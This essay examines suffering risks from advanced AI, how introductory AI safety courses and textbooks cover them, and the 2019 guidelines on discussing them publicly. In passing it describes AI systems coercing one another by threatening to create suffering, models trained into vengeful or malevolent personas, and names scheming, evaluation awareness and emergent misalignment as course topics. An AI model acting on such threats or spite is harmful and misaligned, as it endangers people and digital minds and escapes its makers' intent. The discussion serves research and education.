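# Suffering Risks in AI Safety Courses and the Center on Long-Term Risk's Own Training Programmes

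## What suffering risks are and how people enter AI safety research

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale that is significant relative to the long-term future as a whole. Researchers who study s-risks focus mostly on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because it could give a few agents control of vast resources and because AI systems might themselves become able to suffer. These researchers are a small part of AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing catastrophes. The field has given far more attention to human extinction than to s-risks, and most newcomers enter it through short reading courses that cover s-risks briefly or not at all. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity, teaches the subject in its own courses and fellowships.

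### How much suffering counts

The usual definition of a suffering risk, or s-risk, comes from *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, a 2016 Center on Long-Term Risk paper by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. The paper defines an s-risk as a risk of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", meaning amounts that are large relative to expected future suffering. Expected suffering is the sum of the suffering in each possible future, weighted by that future's probability. The sum includes only suffering that somebody could influence, so it excludes suffering in any part of the universe that nothing from Earth can ever reach.

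Because the measure is relative, whether a disaster counts as an s-risk can depend on unrelated disasters. Suppose a disaster would cause 100 units of suffering, and expected suffering from everything else is 10. The disaster counts as an s-risk. Now suppose researchers discover a second, unrelated disaster that would cause a million units and has a 10 percent chance of happening. Expected suffering rises past 100,000. The first disaster would cause only about a thousandth of that, so it stops being an s-risk, even though it is no milder or less likely than before. The measure also has trouble with a near-certain disaster, because its suffering is already included in the expectation and its arrival barely raises the total. The definition then works only if one compares the future with the disaster to the future without it.

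Other writers set a fixed threshold. In *S-risks*, a talk for newcomers, Max Daniel (2017) defined s-risks as involving severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. In *A typology of s-risks*, Tobias Baumann (2018) requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists now, so he excludes factory farming. For scale, the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*.

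Estimates of how likely s-risks are depend heavily on the definition used. In its problem profile *S-risks*, 80,000 Hours considers it very likely that the future will contain suffering, potentially vastly more than Earth has seen, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. Daniel thought s-risks were not much less likely than extinction from AI, because they require no technology beyond what people worried about AI already expect. This argument seems too hasty, because that technology would only make s-risks possible. An s-risk also requires enormous numbers of suffering minds, and usually an agent with some reason to create them or keep them suffering.

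### S-risks, extinction and existential risk

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk as covering anything that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes a virus that kills every human being, which would leave nobody to suffer but would prevent the lives that people might have gone on to lead. It also includes a permanent dictatorship that settles space and keeps enormous populations there in misery. An AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended could cause both extinction and mass suffering, by killing everyone and then building suffering minds to do its work.

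Daniel accordingly introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risk, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, does the same in an optional note. But this classification doesn't fit every case. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. They call this an s-risk but not an existential risk, because the future is still very close to the best it could have been.

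Althaus and Gloor's example also helps clarify the definition. It contains one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. The unhappy beings are a tiny share of the population, and their suffering is significant only compared with the other suffering that people had reason to expect. The Center on Long-Term Risk's later guide refers to suffering "significant relative to the scale of the long-term future". The comparison has to be with the suffering in that future, because otherwise the definition would exclude Althaus and Gloor's example.

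The distinction affects what people work on. Disaster shelters might save humanity from extinction, but they have roughly no effect on the quality of the survivors' future. Daniel gave a toy example of the opposite case: if every superintelligent AI shut down after 1,000 years, this would hardly help against extinction, but it would end an s-risk that might otherwise last much longer.

### Agential, incidental and natural s-risks

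Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. In an agential s-risk, an agent causes harm deliberately, for example out of sadism, out of hatred for another group, or to carry out a threat. In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is a by-product of pursuing something else, such as cheap goods or scientific knowledge. Those responsible either don't care about the suffering or won't pay for a kinder method. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example.

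A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. Wild animals on Earth suffer from hunger, disease and predation, and the same might happen on very many other planets. Baumann worries less about natural s-risks than about the other kinds, because nobody has seen any sign of alien life. If people took wildlife to other planets, he would class the result as an incidental s-risk.

The line between agential and incidental harm is slightly unclear. 80,000 Hours lists harm from indifference to other groups as agential, while Baumann treats indifference as a typical source of incidental harm.

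### The main routes through AI

Conflict between AI systems can cause suffering even when neither system aims for it. Two systems might want the same resources, with only one having goals that count suffering as bad. The other can then demand concessions and threaten to create suffering unless it gets them. If the first has a fixed policy of refusing, and the second carries out its threat to keep later threats credible, both end up worse off than under a deal. Daniel illustrated this with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a man speeds up time for an uploaded human mind until she has endured months of solitary confinement. He has no interest in her pain as such, but uses it to make her agree to run a household.

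Rational people fight wars even though they have an incentive to reach a deal instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) argues that the well-studied causes of these wars would also apply to AI systems, even very capable ones, to the extent that they behave like the rational players of game theory. CLR tries to address this through its work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that reduce the harm of conflict without changing their bargaining positions.

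Malice is a second route, and it could come from people or from AI. Psychologists have found that Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tend to go together, so people who enjoy cruelty may also be unusually good at manipulating their way into power. Advanced AI could then make their rule very hard to end. Training might also favour vengeful behaviour in AI models, or the models might learn it from human writing. In 2026 CLR decided to concentrate its experiments on malevolent personas (Center on Long-Term Risk, *Summer Update 2026*, 2026). A persona is a stable pattern of character traits that a language model shows across many situations.

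Another risk is a "near miss", in which an AI's makers try to give it a concern for suffering and almost succeed. Most goals an AI might end up with have nothing to do with suffering, but if its goals do involve suffering, a small error could lead it to cause suffering instead of preventing it. OpenAI had a harmless accident of this type in 2019, when a bug led a language model to maximise the outputs that people rated poorly, which the training was supposed to minimise.

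A large part of AI safety is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. The same guide says alignment reduces some s-risks, since an uncontrolled AI might run suffering computations or start conflicts. But it adds that partial progress could make near misses more common, and that a sadist could use a perfectly obedient AI. It concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks.

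Philosophers have not settled whether a computer program can suffer, and the risk of mistreating artificial minds depends on the answer. Daniel said in 2017 that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow it in principle. If those views are right, astronomical numbers of digital minds might be forced to work for a civilisation spread across the stars, or live and die in simulations that scientists run to predict how other civilisations behave. The first such minds might have no language in which to complain. This s-risk is unlikely by default if engineers can easily design minds that do the same work without suffering. Otherwise, preventing it requires someone willing to pay for such a design. Baumann sees the evolution of pain as a bad sign, because it suggests that learning may go faster with some negative signal.

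### Suffering-focused ethics

Interest in s-risks grew out of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that prioritise preventing suffering, especially extreme suffering, over creating happiness. Most of these views leave room for other values. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) argues largely through thought experiments. In one, a traveller can fly to an empty planet and bring a million happy beings into existence, or fly to an inhabited one and lift 1,000 beings out of misery. Many people would choose the second. In another, 1,000 monks are meditating contentedly in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes, and a harmless gas would turn their contentment into euphoria. Releasing the gas seems nice but not very important, whereas turning the mild pain of 1,000 people into agony would matter a great deal.

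These intuitions are widespread, but they may not fully support the conclusions drawn from them. A critic can say that the monks' case relies on status quo bias, because if the monks had started out euphoric, taking the euphoria away might look like a real loss. CLR accepts some of this but replies that the monks would still be perfectly fine. Philosophers have also found that the view that creating happy lives is neutral tends to lead to paradoxes when they try to state it precisely.

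Practical priorities depend heavily on the ratio of the happiness one expects in the future, H, to the suffering one expects, S. Let k be the number of units of happiness a person thinks it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. Helping humanity survive looks good if H/S is greater than k. Some prominent effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) told Althaus and Gloor that they put H/S at a million, which the two thought far too high. If k is 1,000, a person who puts H/S at a million should want humanity to survive, while a person who puts it at 10 should have grave doubts. Anyone who thinks no amount of happiness makes up for torture has, in effect, an infinite k for that kind of suffering.

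A person with a k of 1 can still care about s-risks. Nearly everyone thinks severe suffering is bad, but people disagree a great deal about what makes a future good. Someone unsure of their own moral views therefore has reason to favour work that nearly all views endorse. The work may also achieve a lot for the effort it takes, because so few people do it.

In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Simon Knutsson (2025) argues without summing happiness and suffering. It is acceptable for a driver to expose pedestrians to slightly more danger to rush an injured stranger to hospital, but not just to heighten somebody's pleasure, even if the pleasure is great. If that is right, it is hard to justify exposing future beings, who cannot consent, to a risk of extreme suffering so that others can enjoy a splendid future. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists, but the driver example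 doesn't depend on that doubt.

Daniel called it a flawed argument to say that s-risks are the worst risks and therefore the ones to work on, because probability, tractability and the number of people already working on them also matter. Some philosophers add that humanity should first make sure it survives, so that later generations can work out what matters. CLR replies that s-risks tend to arise in futures where human values no longer shape what happens, and that in those futures survival has not preserved humanity's ability to choose.

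### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute, run entirely by volunteers and with no expenses, according to its *Transparency* page. For most of the following years it was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity. It took its present name in March 2020, after moving to London. Staff left "suffering" out of the name because academics and other outsiders tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism, and put it in the tagline and mission statement instead (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). CLR became an independent UK charity at the end of 2021, and EAF ceased operations in 2025. On its *About us* page, CLR says its primary ethical focus is reducing involuntary suffering, including that of animals and possible artificial minds, and commits to cooperating with people who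 hold other values.

### The usual way into the field

Someone who wants to work in AI safety typically takes an introductory course, then wins a place on a mentored fellowship, then looks for a job. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, including *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course on strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that takes either five days or five weeks. The course page promises applicants that they will leave with "a view on which problems matter most" and on which path suits their skills. In its description of another course, *Technical AI Safety*, BlueDot says it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Its staff look out for promising participants, introduce them to hiring managers and fellowship leads, and give some of them grants.

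Fellowships mostly last about three months, and a senior researcher supervises each small team. Places are scarce. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* puts the chance of getting into SPAR, a part-time online programme, at about 20 percent in autumn 2025 for people who applied to several projects. It puts the acceptance rate for the summer 2026 round of MATS, a full-time programme, at about 5 percent. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives acceptance rates below 3 percent for many fellowships, but forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish a fellowship in 2026.

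With odds like these, applicants have good reason to propose the kind of work that mentors already do, and many of them first learn what that work is in a course. A first project often leads to a first paper and then to a specialism. So if a syllabus omits a problem, people have to learn about it elsewhere before they settle on another one. Nobody can say with much confidence how strong this effect is, and some people will have read about s-risks long before they apply for anything.

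The later steps don't obviously make up for a gap at the start. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* describes the programme's focus as reducing risks from unaligned AI, a description that could cover s-risks but doesn't mention them. 80,000 Hours' *Technical AI safety upskilling resources* lists nine fellowships, but not CLR's. CLR staff do mentor outside their own programmes. In the first half of 2026 they led three SPAR projects with 15 mentees, but these were on how models generalise from their training and how to control what they learn from it, so a newcomer could finish any of them without hearing the term "s-risk".

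## What introductory AI safety courses assign

The published syllabi of AI safety courses at BlueDot, MIT and Harvard do not mention s-risks. Two broader introductory courses, one on effective altruism and one on existential risk, cover them, and both assign the same 2017 talk.

Organisers revise these syllabi often, so each comparison needs a date. Searching for "s-risk", "suffering" and "worse than extinction" should find most discussions of the subject. A course might cover s-risks in a core reading, which everyone should finish before the group meets, cover them in an optional reading, or mention them only in passing.

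### BlueDot's current courses

BlueDot Impact says it has trained 12,000 people. Most people who come to it start with its AGI Strategy course, whose *Unit 1* page listed five units in April 2026. The course begins with the future that participants want and the forces driving AI progress. It then covers what could go wrong, in a unit named "Pathways to Harm", and ends with defences and career plans.

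In Pathways to Harm, participants spend 55 minutes mapping the threats and 35 minutes prioritising them. The unit then has four options:

- power concentration (50 minutes)
- gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence little by little as AI takes over their work and decisions (1 hour 25 minutes)
- catastrophic pandemics (45 minutes)
- the collapse of critical infrastructure (1 hour 25 minutes)

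S-risks are not an option in BlueDot Impact's mapping exercise, and they do not appear in the titles of its readings, as listed on the *Unit 3* page in March 2026. The five core readings include pieces on bioterrorism, on coups carried out with AI's help, and on whether AI could defeat all of humanity. The two optional readings are a piece on cyberattacks and the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

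Participants who choose power concentration study a possible cause of s-risks, because a small group that seized power with AI's help might go on to create one, especially if its leader were cruel. But s-risk researchers also ask what would happen after the takeover, including how long the regime could last, whether it would have any reason to make others suffer, and whether it would control digital minds. A course can cover coups in depth without addressing these questions.

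Titles are weak evidence about content. *Catastrophic AI Scenarios*, another of the core readings, could easily include a paragraph on suffering, and BlueDot requires a free account to view the full course content. Still, a reading mainly about s-risks would probably have that term or a similar one in its title, so s-risks are probably not a main topic of the unit, though some readings may mention them.

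The gap matters more than it would in an ordinary lecture course because participants rank the threats in the readings as part of the prioritising exercise. They could add another threat, but only if they already knew about it.

BlueDot Impact's other main course, Technical AI Safety, had six units in May 2026, according to the course's *Unit 1* page. After an introduction, the course covers training models to be safer, testing them for dangerous behaviour, trying to understand what happens inside them, and limiting the damage if a model is harmful anyway. The last unit is about next steps. No unit or session title refers to s-risks.

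That absence is less telling than the one in AGI Strategy, because Technical AI Safety is organised around methods and its session titles don't mention extinction or pandemics either. Many of the methods would also be useful against s-risks. One session on testing is titled "Evaluations: AI can, but will it?", and a researcher could test whether a model will act spitefully much as they would test whether it will deceive. Participants could therefore learn most of the skills needed for experiments on s-risks without learning that anyone runs them.

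BlueDot's older and more specialised courses are similar. In the 2023 governance course, the unit on catastrophic risks had 17 core and optional items, listed on BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* page, and none has a title about s-risks. One core reading, BlueDot Impact's overview of long-running dangers that AI could make worse, starts by listing bioterrorism, disinformation, misuse of concentrated power, nuclear and conventional war, "other coordination failures", and unknown risks. Conflict between AI systems would fit under coordination failures but isn't listed separately.

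BlueDot Impact's website also has a course on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work together and avoid conflict. The course's *Unit 3* page lists 12 readings on safety, ethics and governance, and again none has a title about s-risks. However, this unit is optional background, and the main units would be a more natural place to discuss threats between AI systems.

### MIT and Harvard

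MAIA, a student group at MIT, runs an eight-week reading group in which participants do all the reading during the weekly meetings, leaving little time for side topics. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), its summer 2026 curriculum, has a week on threat models that covers power-seeking, bioterrorism, cyberwarfare, gradual disempowerment and instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown. The week descriptions contain none of the three search terms.

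The threat list is the same as in the spring 2026 version, although MAIA updated other weeks between the two terms. The week on interpretability and testing, for example, gained material on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that someone is testing it. The organisers apparently saw no reason to change which dangers they teach.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak taught CS 2881, a course on AI safety, at Harvard in autumn 2025. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), he listed 19 questions the course might take up, but warned that it would probably not get to many of them. The questions range from scheming and prompt injection to mass surveillance and war. None is about s-risks, and the post contains none of the search terms.

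Barak's post also includes a plot of possible futures, which shows how s-risks can be overlooked. Its axes are economic output and life expectancy, and Barak had an OpenAI model produce the illustrative figures from various people's predictions. The worst scenario has up to seven billion deaths. Barak wanted the course to focus on how to reach the top right of the plot and avoid the bottom left. The two measures work well for extinction, economic collapse and most wars, but they would miss an s-risk that affected only digital minds. A rich civilisation whose citizens lived very long lives while suffering programs did the work would appear in the top right, next to utopia.

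Applicants had to replicate a version of a well-known experiment on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves badly in many ways. This is close to CLR's work on malevolent personas, so Harvard students were working on a problem that matters for s-risks, though the course outline didn't indicate the connection.

### Were s-risks ever in the standard syllabus?

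BlueDot's courses grew out of AGI Safety Fundamentals, which an effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, started in 2021. One early round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. The researcher Richard Ngo designed the curriculum. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* explains that the same team ran the course under a new name from February 2023.

The old curriculum's full text is public, which makes it a better test than a list of units. The late 2022 version, Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, includes further readings, exercises, notes and discussion prompts for every week. None of the three search terms appears in it or in the outline for the round that began in January 2022.

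But both versions assigned work from CLR. One core reading in the week on AI governance was the first two sections of *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 research agenda by Jesse Clifton, who worked at the organisation now called CLR. Ngo allowed 25 minutes for the reading. The agenda is about cooperation failures, which are interactions between actors with advanced AI that turn out catastrophically worse than they needed to, such as destructive conflict and coercion.

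Ngo also set an exercise on why Clifton's analysis depends on credible commitments. An actor makes a credible commitment when others can be confident that it will do what it says. Two AI systems that would both rather split some resources than fight over them may fight anyway if each expects the other to break the agreement later. Credible commitments would solve that problem, but they also make threats more effective, because the target can no longer dismiss them as bluffs. A participant who worked through this would have understood much of why CLR worries about conflict between AI systems.

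Participants could have read the assigned sections, which begin with the more general language of cooperation failures, without learning that CLR did this research out of concern about suffering. In the agenda's preface, a separate document that the course did not assign, CLR explains that it studies such threats because they could lead to large amounts of suffering. The preface also lists work on s-risks that the agenda leaves out, such as reducing the influence of hatred and sadism and promoting concern for digital minds. The more general language probably made the agenda easier to fit into a week on governance, where Ngo presented it as an alternative way to think about the field.

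In 2023 the agenda was no longer a core reading. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7* page for that year's alignment course lists it first among ten optional resources. Most of the six core readings were about practical policy, such as how governments could monitor AI development and how countries could verify agreements on large training runs.

The organisers seem to have made this change because they were replacing broad, theoretical readings, such as Clifton's agenda, with more concrete ones, not because they had decided against s-risks. The governance week of early 2022 had four core readings, including the agenda. By the end of that year, the organisers had kept the agenda but made one of the other three a further reading and dropped another, Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, from the week. BlueDot also made an audio version of the agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative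 Artificial Intelligence*, for its podcast of course readings, which it probably would not have done if it thought the material unsuitable.

BlueDot then replaced the whole curriculum in 2024, as BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* notes. The unit titles in the new course's *Template Session Plans* (2024) are mostly about technical methods, with no obvious place for the agenda. S-risks were never in this syllabus by name, and the closest thing to them went from core to optional when BlueDot took over.

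A gap in this syllabus matters more than a gap in most because other groups copy it. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) recommended both the alignment and governance curricula to people who wanted to run their own courses. In autumn 2025 TAISI, a student group in Toronto, taught an eight-week fellowship from what it described as almost a copy of BlueDot's alignment curriculum. Copying saves volunteers a lot of work and lets people in different cities learn roughly the same things, but it can also spread a few organisers' omissions to other groups' courses.

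### Two textbooks

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* in 2024. Its opening chapter divides catastrophic AI risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. No heading in the table of contents contains any of the search terms.

None of the roughly 50 sections in the book's table of contents is devoted to s-risks, although the book has more room for them than any of the short courses. A reader could assemble much of the case for worrying about s-risks from the rest of the book, which has sections on wellbeing, happiness and moral uncertainty in one chapter and on game theory, cooperation and conflict in another. The book may mention s-risks in passing, most likely in the sections on conflict and wellbeing, but the table of contents would not show this.

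The AI Safety Atlas is an online textbook from the French Centre for AI Safety. Its section on types of risk, *2.1 Risk Decomposition*, begins by sorting risks by who or what is responsible, starting with misuse. S-risks have no category of their own in such a scheme, since either a sadist misusing AI or a misaligned AI acting alone could cause one. They would fit better in a scheme that sorted risks by how bad the outcome is.

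The Atlas may well have a note about s-risks. Its main authors, Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, also wrote *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the 2025 survey that introduces s-risks in an optional note. If the Atlas treats them the same way, it offers little more than a definition.

### Two courses that include s-risks

The introductory programme on effective altruism has a unit on AI, *6. Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)*. The unit covers the case for worrying about AI and some strategies for reducing the risk, followed by a part headed "Suffering risks". The reading for that part is Daniel's 2017 talk for newcomers, which comes before the list of extra material and so belongs to the main programme. The unit's introduction, which Max Dalton (2022) posted in July 2022, includes s-risks among the topics participants will learn about. Another version of the unit, *6. Smarter than us*,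 adds readings on how to weigh evidence and also has a part on suffering risks.

The other course is the eight-week Existential Risks Introductory Course, which the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, a student-focused group, ran in early 2022 and described in *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* (2022). Week 5 covered dystopias, "lock-in" (a civilisation getting permanently stuck in a terrible state) and risks nobody has thought of yet. Daniel's talk was one of the core readings and took 20 minutes of the week's reading time of a little over two hours.

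This existential risk course is a useful comparison because AGI Safety Fundamentals ran in the same city in the same months. All three core readings in the existential risk course's week on AI were also core readings in AGI Safety Fundamentals: a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*, and a piece on AI systems that find loopholes in their instructions. None of these is about s-risks. The course's talk on s-risks came a week later, alongside dystopias.

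The organisers of AGI Safety Fundamentals probably left s-risks out because of the course's focus, not because they had never heard of them. The course was mainly about why AI systems might pursue the wrong goals and how to prevent that, whereas the existential risk course was about which futures would be terrible. The latter had a week on civilisations that survive in a terrible state, where s-risks were an obvious topic to include.

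The effective altruism programme has a similar reason to include s-risks. Its participants compare problems to find where they could do the most good, which includes considering how bad each problem could get. People could also ask for changes, which helped. When a reader wanted more on s-risks in the handbook that follows the same syllabus, its editor invited suggestions for specific readings.

Both courses also come from effective altruism, the movement in which most interest in s-risks developed. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative said it wanted to introduce existential risk without tying it to any particular philosophy. A commenter objected that the content was almost entirely effective altruist. An organiser conceded that they had not really aimed for ideological independence and had wanted to focus on one area that many effective altruists care about. Familiarity with the movement's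 debates probably makes an organiser more likely to think of s-risks, but it can't be the whole explanation, because AGI Safety Fundamentals came from the same movement.

The type of course doesn't fully explain the pattern either. AGI Strategy is a non-technical course meant to help people decide which threats matter most. By the reasoning that fits the other two courses, it should have room for s-risks, at least as an optional reading. Its organisers may think s-risks are too unlikely or too speculative, or they may want threats that policymakers already take seriously, but the syllabus alone doesn't show which.

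Even participants who learn about s-risks get a dated introduction. Daniel gave the talk in 2017, before anyone had built a language model like those now in use, so it doesn't cover CLR's experiments on model personas. The talk lasts twenty minutes, which is enough to explain what an s-risk is and why someone might care, but probably not enough to show a technically minded participant what they could work on.

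### How thorough the comparison is

The results rest on very different amounts of text, so "none found" means more for some courses than for others.

| Course or textbook | Version | Result | Text searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy (BlueDot) | March–April 2026 | None found | Unit titles, and reading titles for the mapping exercise |
| Technical AI Safety (BlueDot) | May 2026 | None found | Unit and session titles |
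| AI Safety Fundamentals (MAIA) | Spring and summer 2026 | None found | Descriptions of each week |
| CS 2881, Harvard | Autumn 2025 | None found | Planned topics |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals (Ngo) | Late 2022 | None found by name; CLR's agenda was a core reading | Full curriculum |
| AI Alignment (BlueDot) | 2023 | None found by name; CLR's agenda was an optional reading | Reading titles in the governance unit |
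| Center for AI Safety textbook | 2024 | None found | Table of contents |
| AI Safety Atlas | Undated online edition | None found; a passing mention is likely | Opening of the section on types of risk |
| Effective altruism introductory programme | July 2022 and June 2026 | Core reading | Introduction and reading titles |
| Existential Risks Introductory Course | Early 2022 | Core reading | Core reading list |

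The result for AGI Safety Fundamentals is the most reliable because it covers everything Ngo wrote for participants, though not the text of the readings he linked to. The results for current courses are less reliable because a list of units can't rule out that a reading mentions s-risks, and syllabuses don't record what people bring up in discussion. Facilitators who know the subject may well mention it, but participants can't count on having such a facilitator, whereas everyone in a course gets the same core readings.

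### Where BlueDot sends people next

In late November 2026, BlueDot's page for Technical AI Safety listed eight fellowships that participants might go on to: MATS, Astra, Anthropic Fellows, LASR, ERA, Pivotal, ARENA and SPAR. CLR's fellowship was not on the list. BlueDot says its alumni have gone on to all eight and offers to help people decide which to apply for. One of the eight, ERA, is a spin-off from the Cambridge group that taught s-risks in its existential risk course.

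The same page shows 25 organisations where BlueDot's alumni work, including AI companies, government bodies and several small non-profits. CLR isn't there either, but that may mean very little, because the list is a selection meant to impress applicants and CLR is a small employer. The final unit of the course has longer lists of technical, policy and "other" fellowships, which may include CLR's. BlueDot's staff also give individual advice, which isn't published online. CLR's absence from the public list is therefore not good evidence that BlueDot steers people away from it.

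People who already know about s-risks can find CLR easily. 80,000 Hours names it as a key organisation in its profile of s-risks and recommends Daniel's talk as an introduction. But someone looking for a first research placement after a standard AI safety course is much more likely to consult 80,000 Hours' list of fellowships than its profile of s-risks, which the course never mentioned. The list omits CLR's fellowship.

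## The 2019 guidelines on how to talk about suffering risks

Courses might leave out s-risks partly because the people who study them have been wary of publicity. In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which then ran the organisation now called CLR, asked writers to be careful when discussing s-risks in public. Nick Beckstead of the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy wrote a companion document asking people focused on extinction to take s-risks into account. That July, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million.

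### From little contact to a joint effort

Until 2018, people working on extinction and people working on s-risks seldom collaborated, even though both groups worried about AI. In its review of 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation said this lack of collaboration had limited the attention its work on s-risks received. In response to feedback it had sought from others in effective altruism over several years, the foundation promoted its moral views less in public and worked more on finding ways to reduce s-risks, which it thought was more urgent anyway.

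EAF first drafted its guidelines in March 2019. Two months later it held a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area for 21 AI safety and strategy researchers, including people from OpenAI and DeepMind. Beckstead invited some of the participants. By July EAF was sharing both sets of guidelines privately with people who wrote about the long-term future.

### EAF's four recommendations

In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) worried mainly that a reader might decide to prevent suffering by causing human extinction. They thought someone was especially likely to do harm if they held three beliefs together: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that they should maximise expected value by their own lights, even when this conflicts with common-sense morality and most other people's views, and that they should take their explicit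 beliefs literally and act on them.

EAF already argued against acting alone in this way. It didn't want to discourage taking ideas seriously, which is central to effective altruism. That left pessimism about the future, which EAF's own writing might spread, so EAF decided to promote it less and asked others to do the same. It made four recommendations:

1. Write so that nobody comes away thinking about causing extinction. Where possible, discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks without saying how the future could be bad overall.
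2. Be charitable and balanced. Include some of the best arguments against suffering-focused views, going beyond what academic norms require.
3. Promote cooperation and compromise between people with different values.
4. Use vivid descriptions of suffering only where they are essential to the point, and put them in context.

The guidelines applied to all public communication, from social media posts and meetups to books and scholarly papers. EAF told writers to picture their least sophisticated reader and to allow for others garbling the message when they passed it on. It did not want anyone to lie, and it asked writers to choose honesty over cooperation when the two conflicted.

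Writers with riskier material could still share it privately with other researchers instead of putting it online. Vollmer and colleagues said EAF had successfully raised awareness of s-risks this way. In 2019, EAF gave nine internal articles and working papers to participants in its workshops. Private sharing works well for researchers who already know each other, but course designers can't assign papers they have never heard of.

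EAF argued that violence is wrong and that trying to bring about extinction would violate the values of nearly everyone else. It also thought such an attempt would very likely fail or backfire, and so plausibly increase suffering. EAF knew of no instances of violence, but said that anyone who advocated violence was unwelcome in the effective altruism community.

The rest of the case was about EAF's own prospects. If others came to associate s-risk research with a wish to end the world, they might exclude s-risk researchers from the most valuable networks and from work on AI alignment. EAF would also find it harder to recruit talented people and attract large donors. Cooperation might instead bring regular joint retreats with leading alignment researchers and advice from senior ones.

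EAF had another reason to avoid sounding pessimistic. Vollmer and colleagues wrote that most researchers working to reduce suffering expected, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future would be very positive. They worked on s-risks because they gave suffering much more moral weight than happiness, or because so few other people did. An article that focused on terrible futures could therefore leave readers with a bleaker forecast than its author's.

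### What Beckstead asked of everyone else

The companion document went to organisations that wrote about existential risk and the long-term future. In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead asked them to acknowledge that humanity might avoid extinction and still end up with a deeply flawed future, perhaps one with a great deal of suffering. He gave failures of AI alignment and conflict between AI systems as possible causes. He also asked writers to point out where their conclusions relied on assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that future lives will be good on average.

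Five organisations endorsed Beckstead's guidelines: Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the Center for Applied Rationality and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. So did four prominent writers on the long-term future: Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman. Together, these organisations and writers produced much of what newcomers to effective altruism were reading. Beckstead suggested that people writing foundational works ask Vollmer or Gloor for comments, and he listed background reading that included Daniel's 2017 talk.

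Beckstead recommended that writers highlight ideas for mitigating astronomical harms "where appropriate", and put this in bold because it mattered especially to EAF. He advised it only if writers felt comfortable doing so and thought it could help, if they also followed EAF's guidelines, and if the audience might be receptive, such as an advanced audience that was especially open to unusual ideas.

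Under Beckstead's guidelines, the organiser of a beginners' course could tell participants that humanity might survive and still have a terrible future, since he set no condition on saying so. But the organiser would probably leave out research on preventing s-risks unless the participants seemed unusually receptive. EAF's advice points slightly in the opposite direction, because EAF preferred practical work to gloomy forecasts. An organiser trying to follow both might mention bad futures briefly and leave the rest for a more advanced course.

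This is an inference, because neither document discusses courses. "Advanced" was also only an example. Someone who spends several evenings reading about AI takeover may be open to unusual ideas, even if they are new to the field.

### The $1 million grant

Open Philanthropy recommended the grant to support some of EAF's research and its general operations over two years. Beckstead was one of the two grant investigators. With an even split, each year's share was about half of EAF's planned 2020 budget of $994,000.

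Open Philanthropy wrote on the grant page that it shared EAF's wish to prevent suffering but had "felt ambivalent" about much of its work, which it considered speculative. It thought the work could be counterproductive unless EAF communicated carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF, and others Open Philanthropy funded in the area, to put more emphasis on objectives that people with different values share.

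The grant page doesn't mention the guidelines, but EAF said in its own review that it expected them to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and it cited this grant as an example. This shows that EAF saw careful communication as a way to win funding, though it doesn't establish that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a condition of the grant.

### Knutsson's criticism

In October 2019 the philosopher Knutsson (2019) published an essay attacking the arrangement. He had worked at EAF's research institute and was then a doctoral student in Stockholm. He objected that a funder and a grantee had privately coordinated on which ideas about value people should promote, around the time of a $1 million grant. EAF had also suggested that writers cite Beckstead's dissertation and works by several people who endorsed Beckstead's guidelines. Knutsson thought this undermined research and misled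 readers who didn't know about it.

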